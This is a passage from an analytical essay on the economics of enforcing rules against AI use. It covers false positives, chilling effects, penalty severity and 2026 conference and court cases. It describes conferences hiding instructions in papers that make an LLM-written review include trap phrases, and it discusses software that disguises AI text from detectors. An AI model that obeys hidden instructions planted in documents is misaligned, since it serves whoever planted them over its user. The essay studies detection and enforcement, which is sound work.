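Most disputes over AI-written essays are about the act, because everyone agrees which student submitted the essay but not how she wrote it. When a classifier mistakes a biologist's legitimate question for an attempt to build a weapon, the error is also about the act. A ban on a shared or stolen account is usually a mistake about identity. So is an accusation against a data centre's owner when a tenant did the training.

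Shared accounts differ from Lando's example because a company can close an account only once. Suppose a flatmate's misuse has a 20% chance of getting the account banned, and the company detects 90% of violations. A user who complies has a 20% chance of losing the account. A user who violates the rules has a 92% chance, since the account survives only if neither person's misuse gets it banned (0.8 × 0.1 = 8%). Breaking the rules therefore adds 72 points to the risk, compared with 90 points for someone with a private account. The user of a shared account has less reason to comply because the account may be banned anyway. Garoupa and Rizzolli make the general point that identity errors always weaken deterrence if someone can be penalised for another person's crime only when they have escaped a penalty for their own.

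Wrongful penalties can also make an accusation less shameful. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful. If everyone on a campus knows someone a detector wrongly accused, a student who did cheat may lose little reputation when it flags her.

### Chilling

The deterrence condition compares only complying and violating, so it leaves out the chilling that Kaplow weighs against deterrence. A permitted activity worth v is attractive only if

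v > αf

According to Lando, Png described this effect as a tax on the activity. For example, a magazine might run every submission through a detector and refuse to work again with any writer whose work is flagged. Suppose an article pays an honest writer $200 more than her next best job, and losing the magazine as a client would cost her $10,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, her expected loss is $100, and she accepts the work. At 3%, her expected loss is $300, and she turns the work down.

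A noisier detector has a stronger chilling effect, even when the penalty is only just large enough to deter. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.10, each complier's expected loss under the smallest sufficient penalty is about 0.011g. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.50, it is 0.111g, about ten times as large, because the false positive rate is five times higher and the penalty has to be about twice as large to make up for the lower J.

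An enforcer that counts only violations may not notice this loss. If honest writers stop submitting, the magazine will see fewer flagged submissions and might conclude that its policy has worked.

### Vague rules

So far, we have assumed that a person either obeys a rule or breaks it. Many AI rules set an unclear limit on how much help someone may take, such as ICLR's limit on undisclosed "extensive usage". An author under such a rule can reduce the risk of a penalty by staying well below the likely limit.

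Lando summarises the main results on this problem, which come from Steven Shavell's work on accident law and a 1986 paper by Richard Craswell and John Calfee. Moderate uncertainty usually makes people too cautious, because a little extra care greatly reduces their chance of a penalty. If the uncertainty is very large, extra care hardly reduces that chance, and people may become less careful than they would be under a clear rule, though Shavell thought this unlikely.

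A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose that a student may have AI rewrite up to 20% of a thesis, that each 1% saves her an hour, and that a penalty would cost her as much as 120 hours of work. The examiner's estimate of the AI share is right on average but varies around the true figure in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The examiner penalises her if the estimate is above 20%. If she has AI rewrite x% of the thesis, her average benefit in hours is

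x − 120 × Φ((x − 20)/σ)

and she chooses the x that makes this as large as possible.

| Uncertainty σ, in percentage points | Share she has AI rewrite | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% |
| 30 | 100% | 99.6% |

As the uncertainty grows, she first gives up most of the help the rule allows. With σ at 30, she would have a 25% chance of a 120-hour penalty even if she wrote every word herself, so she would lose 30 hours on average. Full use of AI saves her 100 hours and almost certainly brings the penalty, for an average loss of about 20 hours. She therefore breaks the rule completely, although she expects to be caught. The deterrence condition gives the same result, because J between these two choices is about 74%, and 74% of 120 hours is less than the 100 hours she saves.

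Wrongful penalties can strengthen compliance if people can lower their own risk of being penalized. Whether this is good depends on what they do to lower it. A student who avoids a permitted grammar tool loses something useful and protects nobody. A frontier developer that is unsure whether its safety framework requires a safeguard might add it to be safe, which could benefit the public. A regulator may therefore have reason to tolerate some vagueness in rules about dangerous capabilities, while a university should not tolerate it in rules about copy-editing.

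### Defensive writing

Honest writers can also try to lower their risk by changing how they write or by gathering proof of authorship. If a precaution costs c and reduces a writer's false positive rate from α to α′, it is worth taking when

(α − α′)f > c

If a detector wrongly flags a writer's work 0.1% of the time, almost no precaution against a false accusation is worthwhile unless the penalty is enormous. But nearly any precaution is worthwhile for the writer in the last section, whose natural style a detector flags 45% of the time. People whose style resembles AI output therefore bear most of the burden, and they have to spend time on precautions whether or not anyone accuses them.

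Some precautions, such as keeping drafts, improve the evidence. Others, such as adding deliberate mistakes or avoiding formal vocabulary, change only the detection score. They make the writing worse and give no evidence of who wrote it.

Disguising software is the most damaging precaution, because it makes compliers and violators look the same. Authors who use AI only to polish their own work have a strong incentive to use such software. If it worked as well on polished text as on Karr and colleagues' AI rewrites, an author whose institution allows polishing could cut her risk of being wrongly flagged by Pangram from 64% to under 4%. If compliers and violators both used it and the detector flagged each group 4% of the time, J would be 0. Where a rule bans all AI editing, an honest author who ran her own prose through the software only because she feared the detector would become a violator.

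This makes it hard to tell from flags alone whether a detector reduces AI use. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 students cheat, and that the detector initially flags 900 of them along with 90 honest students. Half of the cheats then start using software that disguises AI text, which cuts their detection rate to 4%. The detector now flags 450 of the other cheats, 20 of those who use the software and the same 90 honest students. The total number of flags falls by 43%, from 990 to 560, although the number of cheats hasn't changed.

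A university could get a better answer by announcing the detector in randomly chosen courses and not in others. It would need a measure of AI use that students can't evade by changing their text, such as a comparison with work they write under supervision. To find out whether the detector also discourages permitted uses of AI, the university could survey students anonymously about which permitted tools they had stopped using.

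## Can harsher penalties make up for weak detection?

Harsher penalties can make up for rare checks, but they are a poor remedy for inaccurate ones. Economists have long argued that an enforcer can save money by checking rarely and punishing severely. This argument rests on several assumptions, most of which fail for at least some AI rules.

### Becker's argument

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, a reprint of his 1968 essay) starts from the cost of the police, courts and equipment needed to discover offences and convict offenders. Detection is expensive, while collecting a large fine costs little more than collecting a small one. In models of this tradition, the best policy is therefore to monitor infrequently and impose the maximum penalty for every violation, according to Andreoni's *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991). Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of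 fines and imprisonment* (1984) credits Becker with showing that if people care only about average outcomes, the best fine is everything a person owns.

For example, suppose a violation is worth $100 to each of 10,000 people, checking one person costs $20, and the checks have the same error rates as the detector in earlier sections (α = 1%, β = 10%). If the enforcer checks everyone, the deterrence condition from the last section requires a fine of about $112. If it checks a random tenth, the fine has to be ten times as large.

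| Share checked | Cost of checks | Smallest fine that deters | Compliers wrongly fined, if everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | $112 | 100 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $1,124 | 10 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $11,236 | 1 |

All three policies deter equally well, and the last one saves $198,000. Compliers as a group lose about $11,200 under each policy. If losing $11,236 is exactly 100 times as bad as losing $112, compliers have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

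Inaccurate checks, by contrast, lead to fines for compliers. If the enforcer checks everyone with the noisier detector from the last section (α = 5%, β = 50%), 500 compliers each pay a $222 fine, about $111,000 in total.

### Counting the harm to the wrongly accused

The harm a penalty does can grow faster than the penalty itself. Someone who loses a week's pay may have to cut back, while someone who loses a year's pay may lose their home.

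Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how this affects Becker's argument. They model an institution, such as a lender, that scores applicants and checks some of their claims. Let p be the probability that the lender detects a false claim, and let Δ be the difference between an applicant's payoff from being accepted and their payoff from being caught lying. Δ therefore includes both the lost loan and any added penalty.

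In one of their examples, acceptance is worth 1 and Δ is 2. An applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or can overstate their assets, at a cost of 0.2. With a detection rate of 5%, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. With a rate of 40% it costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. In general, an applicant stays honest if

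pΔ ≥ D

where D is the gain from cheating, here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Only the product of p and Δ matters to a potential cheat. A detection rate of 20% with a Δ of 2 deters as well as a rate of 10% with a Δ of 4.

The checks also flag honest applicants, at a rate of rp. The ratio r is the inverse of a flag's likelihood ratio, so if r = 0.1, a cheat is ten times as likely as an honest applicant to be flagged. (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this ratio α, but α often denotes the false positive rate, which here is rp.)

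Once pΔ reaches D, more checks deter nobody else. With Δ at 2, raising the detection rate from 20% to 40% would have no effect except to double the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged, from 2% to 4%. If honest applicants' average loss, rpΔ, exceeded the value of acceptance, qualified people would stop applying.

An institution that wants just enough deterrence sets p = D/Δ, and still has to choose between more detection and a larger penalty. Let q be the share of applicants who are qualified and honest, c the cost of detection, and κ the weight given to harm. Suppose that each wrongly flagged applicant suffers harm of κΔ²/2, so that doubling Δ quadruples the harm. The average costs per applicant are

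institution's own cost: (qr + c)D/Δ

harm to the wrongly accused: κqr × (D/Δ) × Δ²/2 = κqrDΔ/2

The first line includes qr because the institution loses a good applicant whenever it wrongly rejects one. This cost falls as Δ rises, so an institution that ignores the second line chooses the maximum penalty and the least checking. A planner who counts both lines minimises their sum. The sum is smallest where (qr + c)/Δ² = κqr/2, which gives

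Δ = √(2(qr + c)/(κqr))

With q = 0.5, r = 0.1, c = 0.05 and κ = 1, the best Δ is 2. Since acceptance is worth 1, a cheat should lose the acceptance and pay a penalty of equal value. With D at 0.4, the alternatives compare as follows:

| Δ | Detection rate p | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Institution's own cost | Harm to the wrongly accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rejection only) | 40% | 4% | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
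| 2 | 20% | 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 10% | 1% | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

If the law capped Δ at 8, an institution that ignored the harm would choose the option in the last row. It could truthfully report the fewest wrongful accusations, although the total cost would be more than twice as high as necessary.

The gain from cheating, D, multiplies both costs, so it doesn't affect the best Δ. If better chatbots doubled the gain, the planner would double the detection rate to 40% and leave the penalty alone. Expensive checks do justify a larger penalty, as Becker thought. Raising c from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the best Δ to about 4.7. More accurate flags also justify a larger penalty, because fewer innocent people suffer it. With r at 0.01 and c back at 0.05, the best Δ is again about 4.7.

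The disagreement with Becker depends on how the harm to the wrongly accused grows with Δ. If it grew only in proportion to Δ, they would lose the same total under every mix, as in the $112 example, and the planner, like Becker, would choose the maximum penalty. Proportional harm is a fair approximation for a large company that pays a modest fine, but it is much less plausible for a student facing expulsion.

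The model has other limits. It assumes that applicants know the detection rate in advance, that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one, and that there is only one round, with no appeals or compensation. The formula applies only if its answer lies between D and the legal maximum. In the simple version behind the formula, wrongful flags also don't weaken deterrence, because an unqualified person who decides not to cheat doesn't apply and so faces no check. But a student has to submit an essay whether or not she cheats, so she risks a wrongful flag even if she is honest. Deterring her requires p(1 − r)Δ ≥ D, which raises the necessary detection rate at Δ = 2 from 20% to 22%.

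An AI company that wrongly closes an account is in much the same position as the lender. It loses a subscription, while the customer may lose much more. Unless customers can appeal or easily switch to another provider, the company has little financial reason to choose more careful checks over harsher bans.

### Violators with little to lose

People differ in how much they would lose from a penalty. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a uniform detection rate of 20% deters someone who would gain 0.4 from cheating only if they would lose at least 2 from the penalty. Deterring everyone else might take more effort than it is worth, so some cheating can remain even under the best policy.

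Becker's argument is weakest for violators who can't pay the fine. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if their assets don't cover what they legally owe. Suppose a small developer has $2 million and would gain $1 million by skipping a required safety test. A $50 million fine deters it no more than a $2 million fine, so fines deter it only if the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by at least 50 percentage points. If it would gain $3 million, no fine is enough, even with perfect detection. A legal cap on fines limits deterrence in the same way for a company that could afford to pay more.

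Polinsky and Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) shows that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people, and may be below that of most people. An enforcer has to check often enough to deter people with little money. When it checks that often, it can deter the rich without taking everything they have.

A regulator could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy liability insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements can improve incentives but may shut out parties with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. Insurance would therefore add little where the regulator can't tell whether a developer follows its safety framework,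 unless insurers had better access.

Even a permanent account ban is a weak penalty if the user can easily return. If a new account costs $5, the ban costs the user about $5. A spammer who earns $10 from each account before losing it will carry on even if the company catches every account. The company can make bans harsher only by making it harder to return, for example by verifying identities.

### Enforcers who hesitate

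Becker also treats the chance of a penalty and its size as separate choices. Andreoni argues that the size affects the chance where conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. As the penalty rises, a jury demands more certainty and convicts less often, so maximum penalties may encourage crime.

The bell-curve model from earlier sections shows when this would happen. Suppose an enforcer regards a wrongful penalty of size f as 10 times as bad as a missed violation, one of 10f as 100 times as bad, and one of 100f as 1,000 times as bad. With 10% violators, it needs a likelihood ratio of 90 before it imposes f, 900 for 10f and 9,000 for 100f. In the table, strong evidence comes from the usual detector (d = 3.61). Weak evidence comes from a detector with d = 2, which misses 63% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%.

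| Penalty | Violators penalised, strong evidence | Average penalty per violator | Violators penalised, weak evidence | Average penalty per violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 71% | 0.71f | 11% | 0.11f |
| 10f | 47% | 4.7f | 0.8% | 0.08f |
| 100f | 24% | 24f | 0.02% | 0.02f |

With strong evidence, a tenfold penalty still deters much more, despite the extra caution. With weak evidence, the enforcer becomes so reluctant that the tenfold penalty deters less than the original one. Harsher penalties therefore backfire in the very situation where an institution is most tempted to rely on them. (The table holds the share of violators at 10%. If violations became more common, the enforcer would need less evidence and the effect would be smaller.)

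English juries convicted less often when penalties were severe. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at London's Old Bailey from 1772 to 1871. Parliament abolished the death penalty for different offences at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in conviction rates across offences. Abolition raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The chance rose by about 5 percentage points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts across the Atlantic, and both effects lasted.

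The effect of harsher penalties on violators is less clear. Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel (2014), in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*, had 192 participants each play both a judge and a potential thief. The thief could take 2,400 tokens intended for charity. The judge saw only whether the money was gone, and there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that it would vanish even if nobody stole it. Doubling the fine from 2,400 to 4,800 tokens reduced the share of cases in which judges would punish from 37% to 30%, but theft still fell from 60% to 44%.

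At the 50% level, the judges cancelled out the larger fine by punishing 20% of the time instead of 45%. The extra fine a thief could expect fell slightly, from 23% to 20% of the amount stolen, yet theft dropped from 66% to 44%. Players received no feedback between rounds, so the thieves couldn't learn how lenient the judges had become. Students or authors who deal with the same institution for years might find out how lenient it is.

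Enforcers can also respond to doubt with a lighter penalty, which *Miscarriages of Justice in Judges' Mind* (Ottone, Ponzano and colleagues, 2025) calls "compensatory leniency". Participants in its experiment chose both the verdict and the severity of punishment, and used both to balance the risks of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. In a 2022 version of the study, participants were also willing to pay for more evidence to eliminate both errors. The 2025 experiment suggests that people use milder penalties when they have the option, though it doesn't establish that larger penalties reduce convictions. If a university makes expulsion the only penalty for AI use, an instructor with a moderately suspicious essay may decide not to report it.

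A classifier that bans accounts at a fixed score applies the same threshold however harsh the penalty is. The company keeps the extra deterrence from a harsher penalty, but innocent users lose the protection that a human judge's reluctance to impose it would have given them.

### Reasons to stop at a small violation

If every violation carries the maximum penalty, someone who has already committed a small violation has little reason to avoid a larger one. Andreoni notes that penalties in most countries rise with the severity of the crime, which is inconsistent with a policy of maximum penalties for everything.

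Suppose a company would gain $60 million by slightly exceeding a limit on AI training and $80 million by greatly exceeding it. The chance of detection is 50% and the fine is $100 million in both cases. The expected fine is therefore $50 million, which leaves an expected net gain of $10 million from the small violation and $30 million from the large one, so the company chooses the large one. If the fine for the small violation is cut to $40 million, the expected fine for it falls to $20 million and the expected net gain rises to $40 million, so the company chooses the small violation instead.

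With the lower fine, a company that would gain $45 million from the small violation, and no more than that from the large one, no longer complies. Better detection of large violations avoids this problem. If the chance of detecting the large violation were 80%, committing it would bring no gain on average, even with the same $100 million fine for both violations.

Reporting deadlines raise the same problem. If the fine for reporting a safety incident a day late is the same as for never reporting it, a developer that has missed the deadline has a reason to stay silent. Fines under California's SB 53 depend on severity, so a late report could draw a smaller fine than no report.

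### Evidence from policing and prisons

For someone who cares only about the average fine, doubling the chance of being fined is the same as doubling the fine. Real offenders seem to react more to the chance of a fine than to its size. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally believed this, although he knew of no prominent theory that explained it.

Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the research, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He considers five studies of imprisonment convincing:

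- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, strongly encouraged people to pay overdue court fines.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one such conviction.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
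- Two studies looked for a fall in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts could try them, and neither found convincing evidence of one. In one of the two, young men did think that their risk of jail for car theft had risen, by 5.2 percentage points.

Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns. A short prison sentence deters some people compared with no punishment, but adding years to an already long sentence deters few more. If fines work the same way, following Becker's advice to use the maximum penalty means raising fines even where increases add the least deterrence.

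The evidence on policing is more consistent. In one randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime locations reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Tyler (2025), a later review, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last as deterrents. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's review from the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. That wording can mislead, because Nagin stresses that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. If a university flagged every violation but never acted on any, students would soon stop being deterred.

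### How far the evidence applies to companies

Most of these studies are about street crime and prison, so their findings on severity may not apply to corporate fines. Extra years on a long sentence are far in the future, so many offenders may give them little thought. A company pays a larger fine all at once, and its lawyers can estimate the likely amount before it decides whether to comply.

The lesson on certainty is also less reliable for AI rules. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being visible, and finds little evidence that rapid response or better investigation deters much. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose less. Breaking an AI rule is usually more like fraud, and detectors and audits usually check for it afterwards. A supervised exam or an inspector stationed in a data centre is closer to a police patrol,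 though.

Tax enforcement is a better comparison because tax auditors also check what people report about themselves. But they can often compare a return with records from an employer or a bank. A regulator who reads a developer's account of its own safety tests may have nothing independent to compare it with, so doubling the number of audits may not double the chance of finding a violation.

Nagin also suggests that certainty matters partly because someone who is arrested can lose their reputation and livelihood whatever the court decides. A public investigation might do the same to an AI company by driving away customers or investors. Regulators could then deter violations with fairly small fines, but an innocent company would suffer much of the penalty before it had a chance to clear itself.

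Large companies are probably closer than teenage car thieves to the calculating offender in Becker's model, so harsher penalties may work better on them. But a company's shareholders pay the fine, rather than the managers who decide whether to comply. A manager who earns a bonus for releasing a model early, and expects to leave before any investigation ends, has little reason to care how large the fine is.

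## What happened when conferences and courts punished AI use?

In 2026, AI conferences rejected hundreds of papers under their AI rules, and courts dealt with a growing number of filings that cited nonexistent cases. The quality of the evidence varied greatly. ICML's planted phrases almost never flag an innocent reviewer, but they miss most violators. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used detector scores, which flagged a much larger share of authors, but their error rate is less certain. It is easy to prove that a reference is invented, but the reference alone doesn't show who or what invented it.

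### Hidden phrases at ICML

Reviewers under ICML's Policy A had agreed not to use LLMs, and none of those assigned to it had strongly preferred Policy B. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any particular one is below one in ten billion.

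The chance of an accidental match is higher because a review may contain several phrases from the list. A review with eight of them contains 28 pairs, so its chance of an accidental match is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 500 million. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, count roughly 53,000 Policy A reviews. If each contained eight listed phrases, the chance of at least one wrong match would be about 1 in 10,000, the same as the organisers' published figure.

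A reviewer's writing style doesn't affect this calculation, because the draw is random. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, also tested planting a fake citation instead of phrases. More than 94% of the marked reviews still contained the citation after a second LLM had paraphrased them.

The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, and a person checked every case. Agarwal and colleagues report that the conference deleted all the flagged reviews and dismissed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers by the 398 violators who were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review in return for having their own work reviewed. The other 108 violators weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost no papers for the same offence.

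ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by an author who neglects reviewing duties, "regardless of the merit". ICML received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, an average of at least three authors per paper. If the rejected papers were typical, the rejections affected about 1,000 co-authors, counting a person once per paper. The threat of rejection gives co-authors a reason to nominate a reliable colleague as a reviewer and remind them of the rules, but they can't watch that colleague write a confidential review.

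Most violators probably went undetected. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that it works mainly on careless reviewers. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues after the review process had ended, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. If 22.5% of reviews broke the rule and the phrases exposed 1.5%, the method caught about one violation in 15. This estimate is rough because the survey was voluntary and counted reviewers rather than reviews. The method also could not detect reviewers who asked a chatbot to polish a paragraph without uploading the paper.

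With a detection rate of about 7% and almost no false positives, the penalty has to exceed 15 times the gain to deter violations. A paper can take months to write, while an LLM might save a reviewer a few hours, so rejection was probably severe enough to deter a reviewer who expected a 7% chance of being caught. But a reviewer who knew about the phrases could delete them in a minute, and no penalty would deter a reviewer who was sure this would work.

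### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026, and several reviewers complained. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replies that researchers gave that effort "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

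Auer converted a paper to a Word document, which made the hidden instruction visible, and assumed that the paper's authors were trying to manipulate the review. He initially rejected the paper, then withdrew his objection when he found a hidden instruction in a second one. NeurIPS tells reviewers who ask about the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may reject an innocent author's work. ICML's figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't include this kind of mistake because it covers only wrongful flags against reviewers.

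The choice of phrases also matters. The phrases NeurIPS used included "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unaided, and the AI researcher Sara Atito found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same ordinary phrases in every paper, it lost the benefit of choosing them at random, and its false positive rate depends on how often reviewers write those phrases anyway. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the method less effective.

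### Detector scores at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. For 2026, the track's chairs required people to write the papers themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, an AI detector, rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without an ordinary appeal, and asked for proof of compliance for another 123 (12.7%).

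Pangram divides a document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags each window that it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags. A score of 100% therefore means substantial AI use in many parts of the paper, not that AI wrote every word (NeurIPS, 2026).

For example, suppose an author has AI rewrite the first 100 words of every 300. With 300-word windows, every window contains AI text, so the paper might score 100%. With 100-word windows, only one window in three does, so the score should be about 33%. When the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But the smaller windows also missed more AI-written papers. Ten papers that ChatGPT had written all scored 100% with the normal windows, but only seven reached 90% with the smaller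 ones.

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above this threshold | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
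| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance |

The third row sets a lower threshold for authors who claim to have used no AI. This makes some sense, because a score of 60% is more suspicious from them than from authors who admit to copy-editing. But an author who wrote every word and truthfully said so could lose a paper at 50%, while an author who declared some AI use was safe below 80%. The second row relies partly on an author's other submissions, which may reveal a pattern of violations but may also show only that the detector repeatedly misclassifies that author's style.

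### Were the NeurIPS thresholds justified?

To check for false positives, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that took place before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50% or more. By the formula for tests with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%, which would mean about 18 wrong flags if people had written all 969 submissions. The chairs took action against 301, so most of those papers almost certainly contained AI text. (The published check used the normal windows rather than the smaller ones, but smaller windows lowered scores on the 2026 papers and probably wouldn't have added many wrong flags.)

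The rule permitted some AI editing, though, and the chairs couldn't use the 2022 papers to measure how often Pangram flags permitted editing. To test this, they took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible edits and none of the permissible ones. It also never flagged a passage in which AI had completed 20% or less of the text.

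Finding no flags in only ten passages is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 26% for that kind of edit. A paper needs many flagged windows to reach 80%, which would protect its author if errors were random. But if someone has AI polish a whole paper in the same way, the same error may occur in every window. Karr and colleagues' result adds to this concern, since Pangram flagged 64% of their older abstracts after Gemini had polished them. Gemini may have changed those abstracts more than the NeurIPS rule allowed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A test on several hundred whole papers with permitted edits would show which result is the better guide to how often such papers are wrongly flagged.

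Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue more broadly against using detectors to enforce such rules. A detector estimates whether AI wrote the text, but most conferences need to know whether somebody used AI in a forbidden way. For example, most policies allow a reviewer to write a review and have AI correct the English, but forbid pasting a confidential paper into a chatbot, even if the reviewer writes every word of the review. A detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer.

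They also argue that a conference should choose the false accusation rate it will tolerate before it sees any cases, and measure the actual rate on work produced in permitted ways. The NeurIPS chairs chose smaller windows after seeing how many papers scored 100%. That change favoured authors, but the chairs never stated an error rate for authors who followed the rule. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that most flags will be wrong when violations are rare, but this is less relevant to this track because so many of its submissions appear to have contained AI text.

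In their reply, the chairs admit that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often "indistinguishable" from those who break the rule, but think it unfair to burden the research community with telling them apart. An author in the appeal group had to supply a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The published rule had asked authors to declare their AI use, but not to keep drafts. An innocent author who had kept saving over the same file might have had nothing to submit, and one who had used no AI couldn't identify a "pre-AI" version, although the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

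The chairs published their account before 15 June, the deadline for this evidence, so it doesn't give the outcome of the appeals. Even a full count of the outcomes would be hard to interpret. Authors could withdraw instead of appealing, and some who had complied would have lost their appeals because they had no drafts. The count also wouldn't cover the 178 papers rejected without an ordinary appeal.

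### Invented references in papers

LLMs sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. Conferences can punish authors for these references without deciding whether AI wrote the paper. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR treated such references as a breach of its ethics code, and used AI detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. It acted on a paper only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. If a detector wrongly flagged a paper, the paper therefore received extra scrutiny rather than a rejection.

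The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Software flagged possible problems, and the programme chairs and senior area chairs confirmed each one before rejecting the papers. ACL applied the rule to any invented reference, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so it didn't have to establish where the reference came from. The association's executive later required the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

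Earlier conferences had published many such papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified about 300 papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences, half of them at EMNLP 2025. An independent analysis found at least 53 such papers among those accepted at NeurIPS 2025, according to the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026). The post raises the questions of whether a conference should retract such a paper or let its authors correct it, and what one false reference implies about the quality of the rest.

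For its 2026 conference, EMNLP will check every bibliography entry with software from GPTZero, and senior organisers will examine the flagged entries. A single reference that they can't verify may lead to rejection, and the conference may bar all the paper's authors from submitting to its 2026 and 2027 meetings. Real references can also be hard to verify, because an old thesis or a book in a less common language may be missing from academic databases, and a typing error can make a paper hard to find. The human check should catch most of these cases if the organisers look beyond the databases or ask the author for a copy.

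### Invented cases in court

Judges can check a citation by looking for the case. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, including a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

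In most entries, nobody established which tool generated the invented material. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer that Vaquill counted, the database lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. Courts seldom need to identify the tool, because a lawyer is responsible for a filing whatever software produced it.

People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and often receive only a warning. Penalties for lawyers vary much more:

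| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–2026) | $110,204, the largest sum for an American lawyer in the database |
| *Payne v. State* (2026) | Six-month ban from appearing before Georgia's Supreme Court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension |

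Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers list a sum above $1, and the median among those is $3,000. Several judges said honesty would have reduced the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, for example, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

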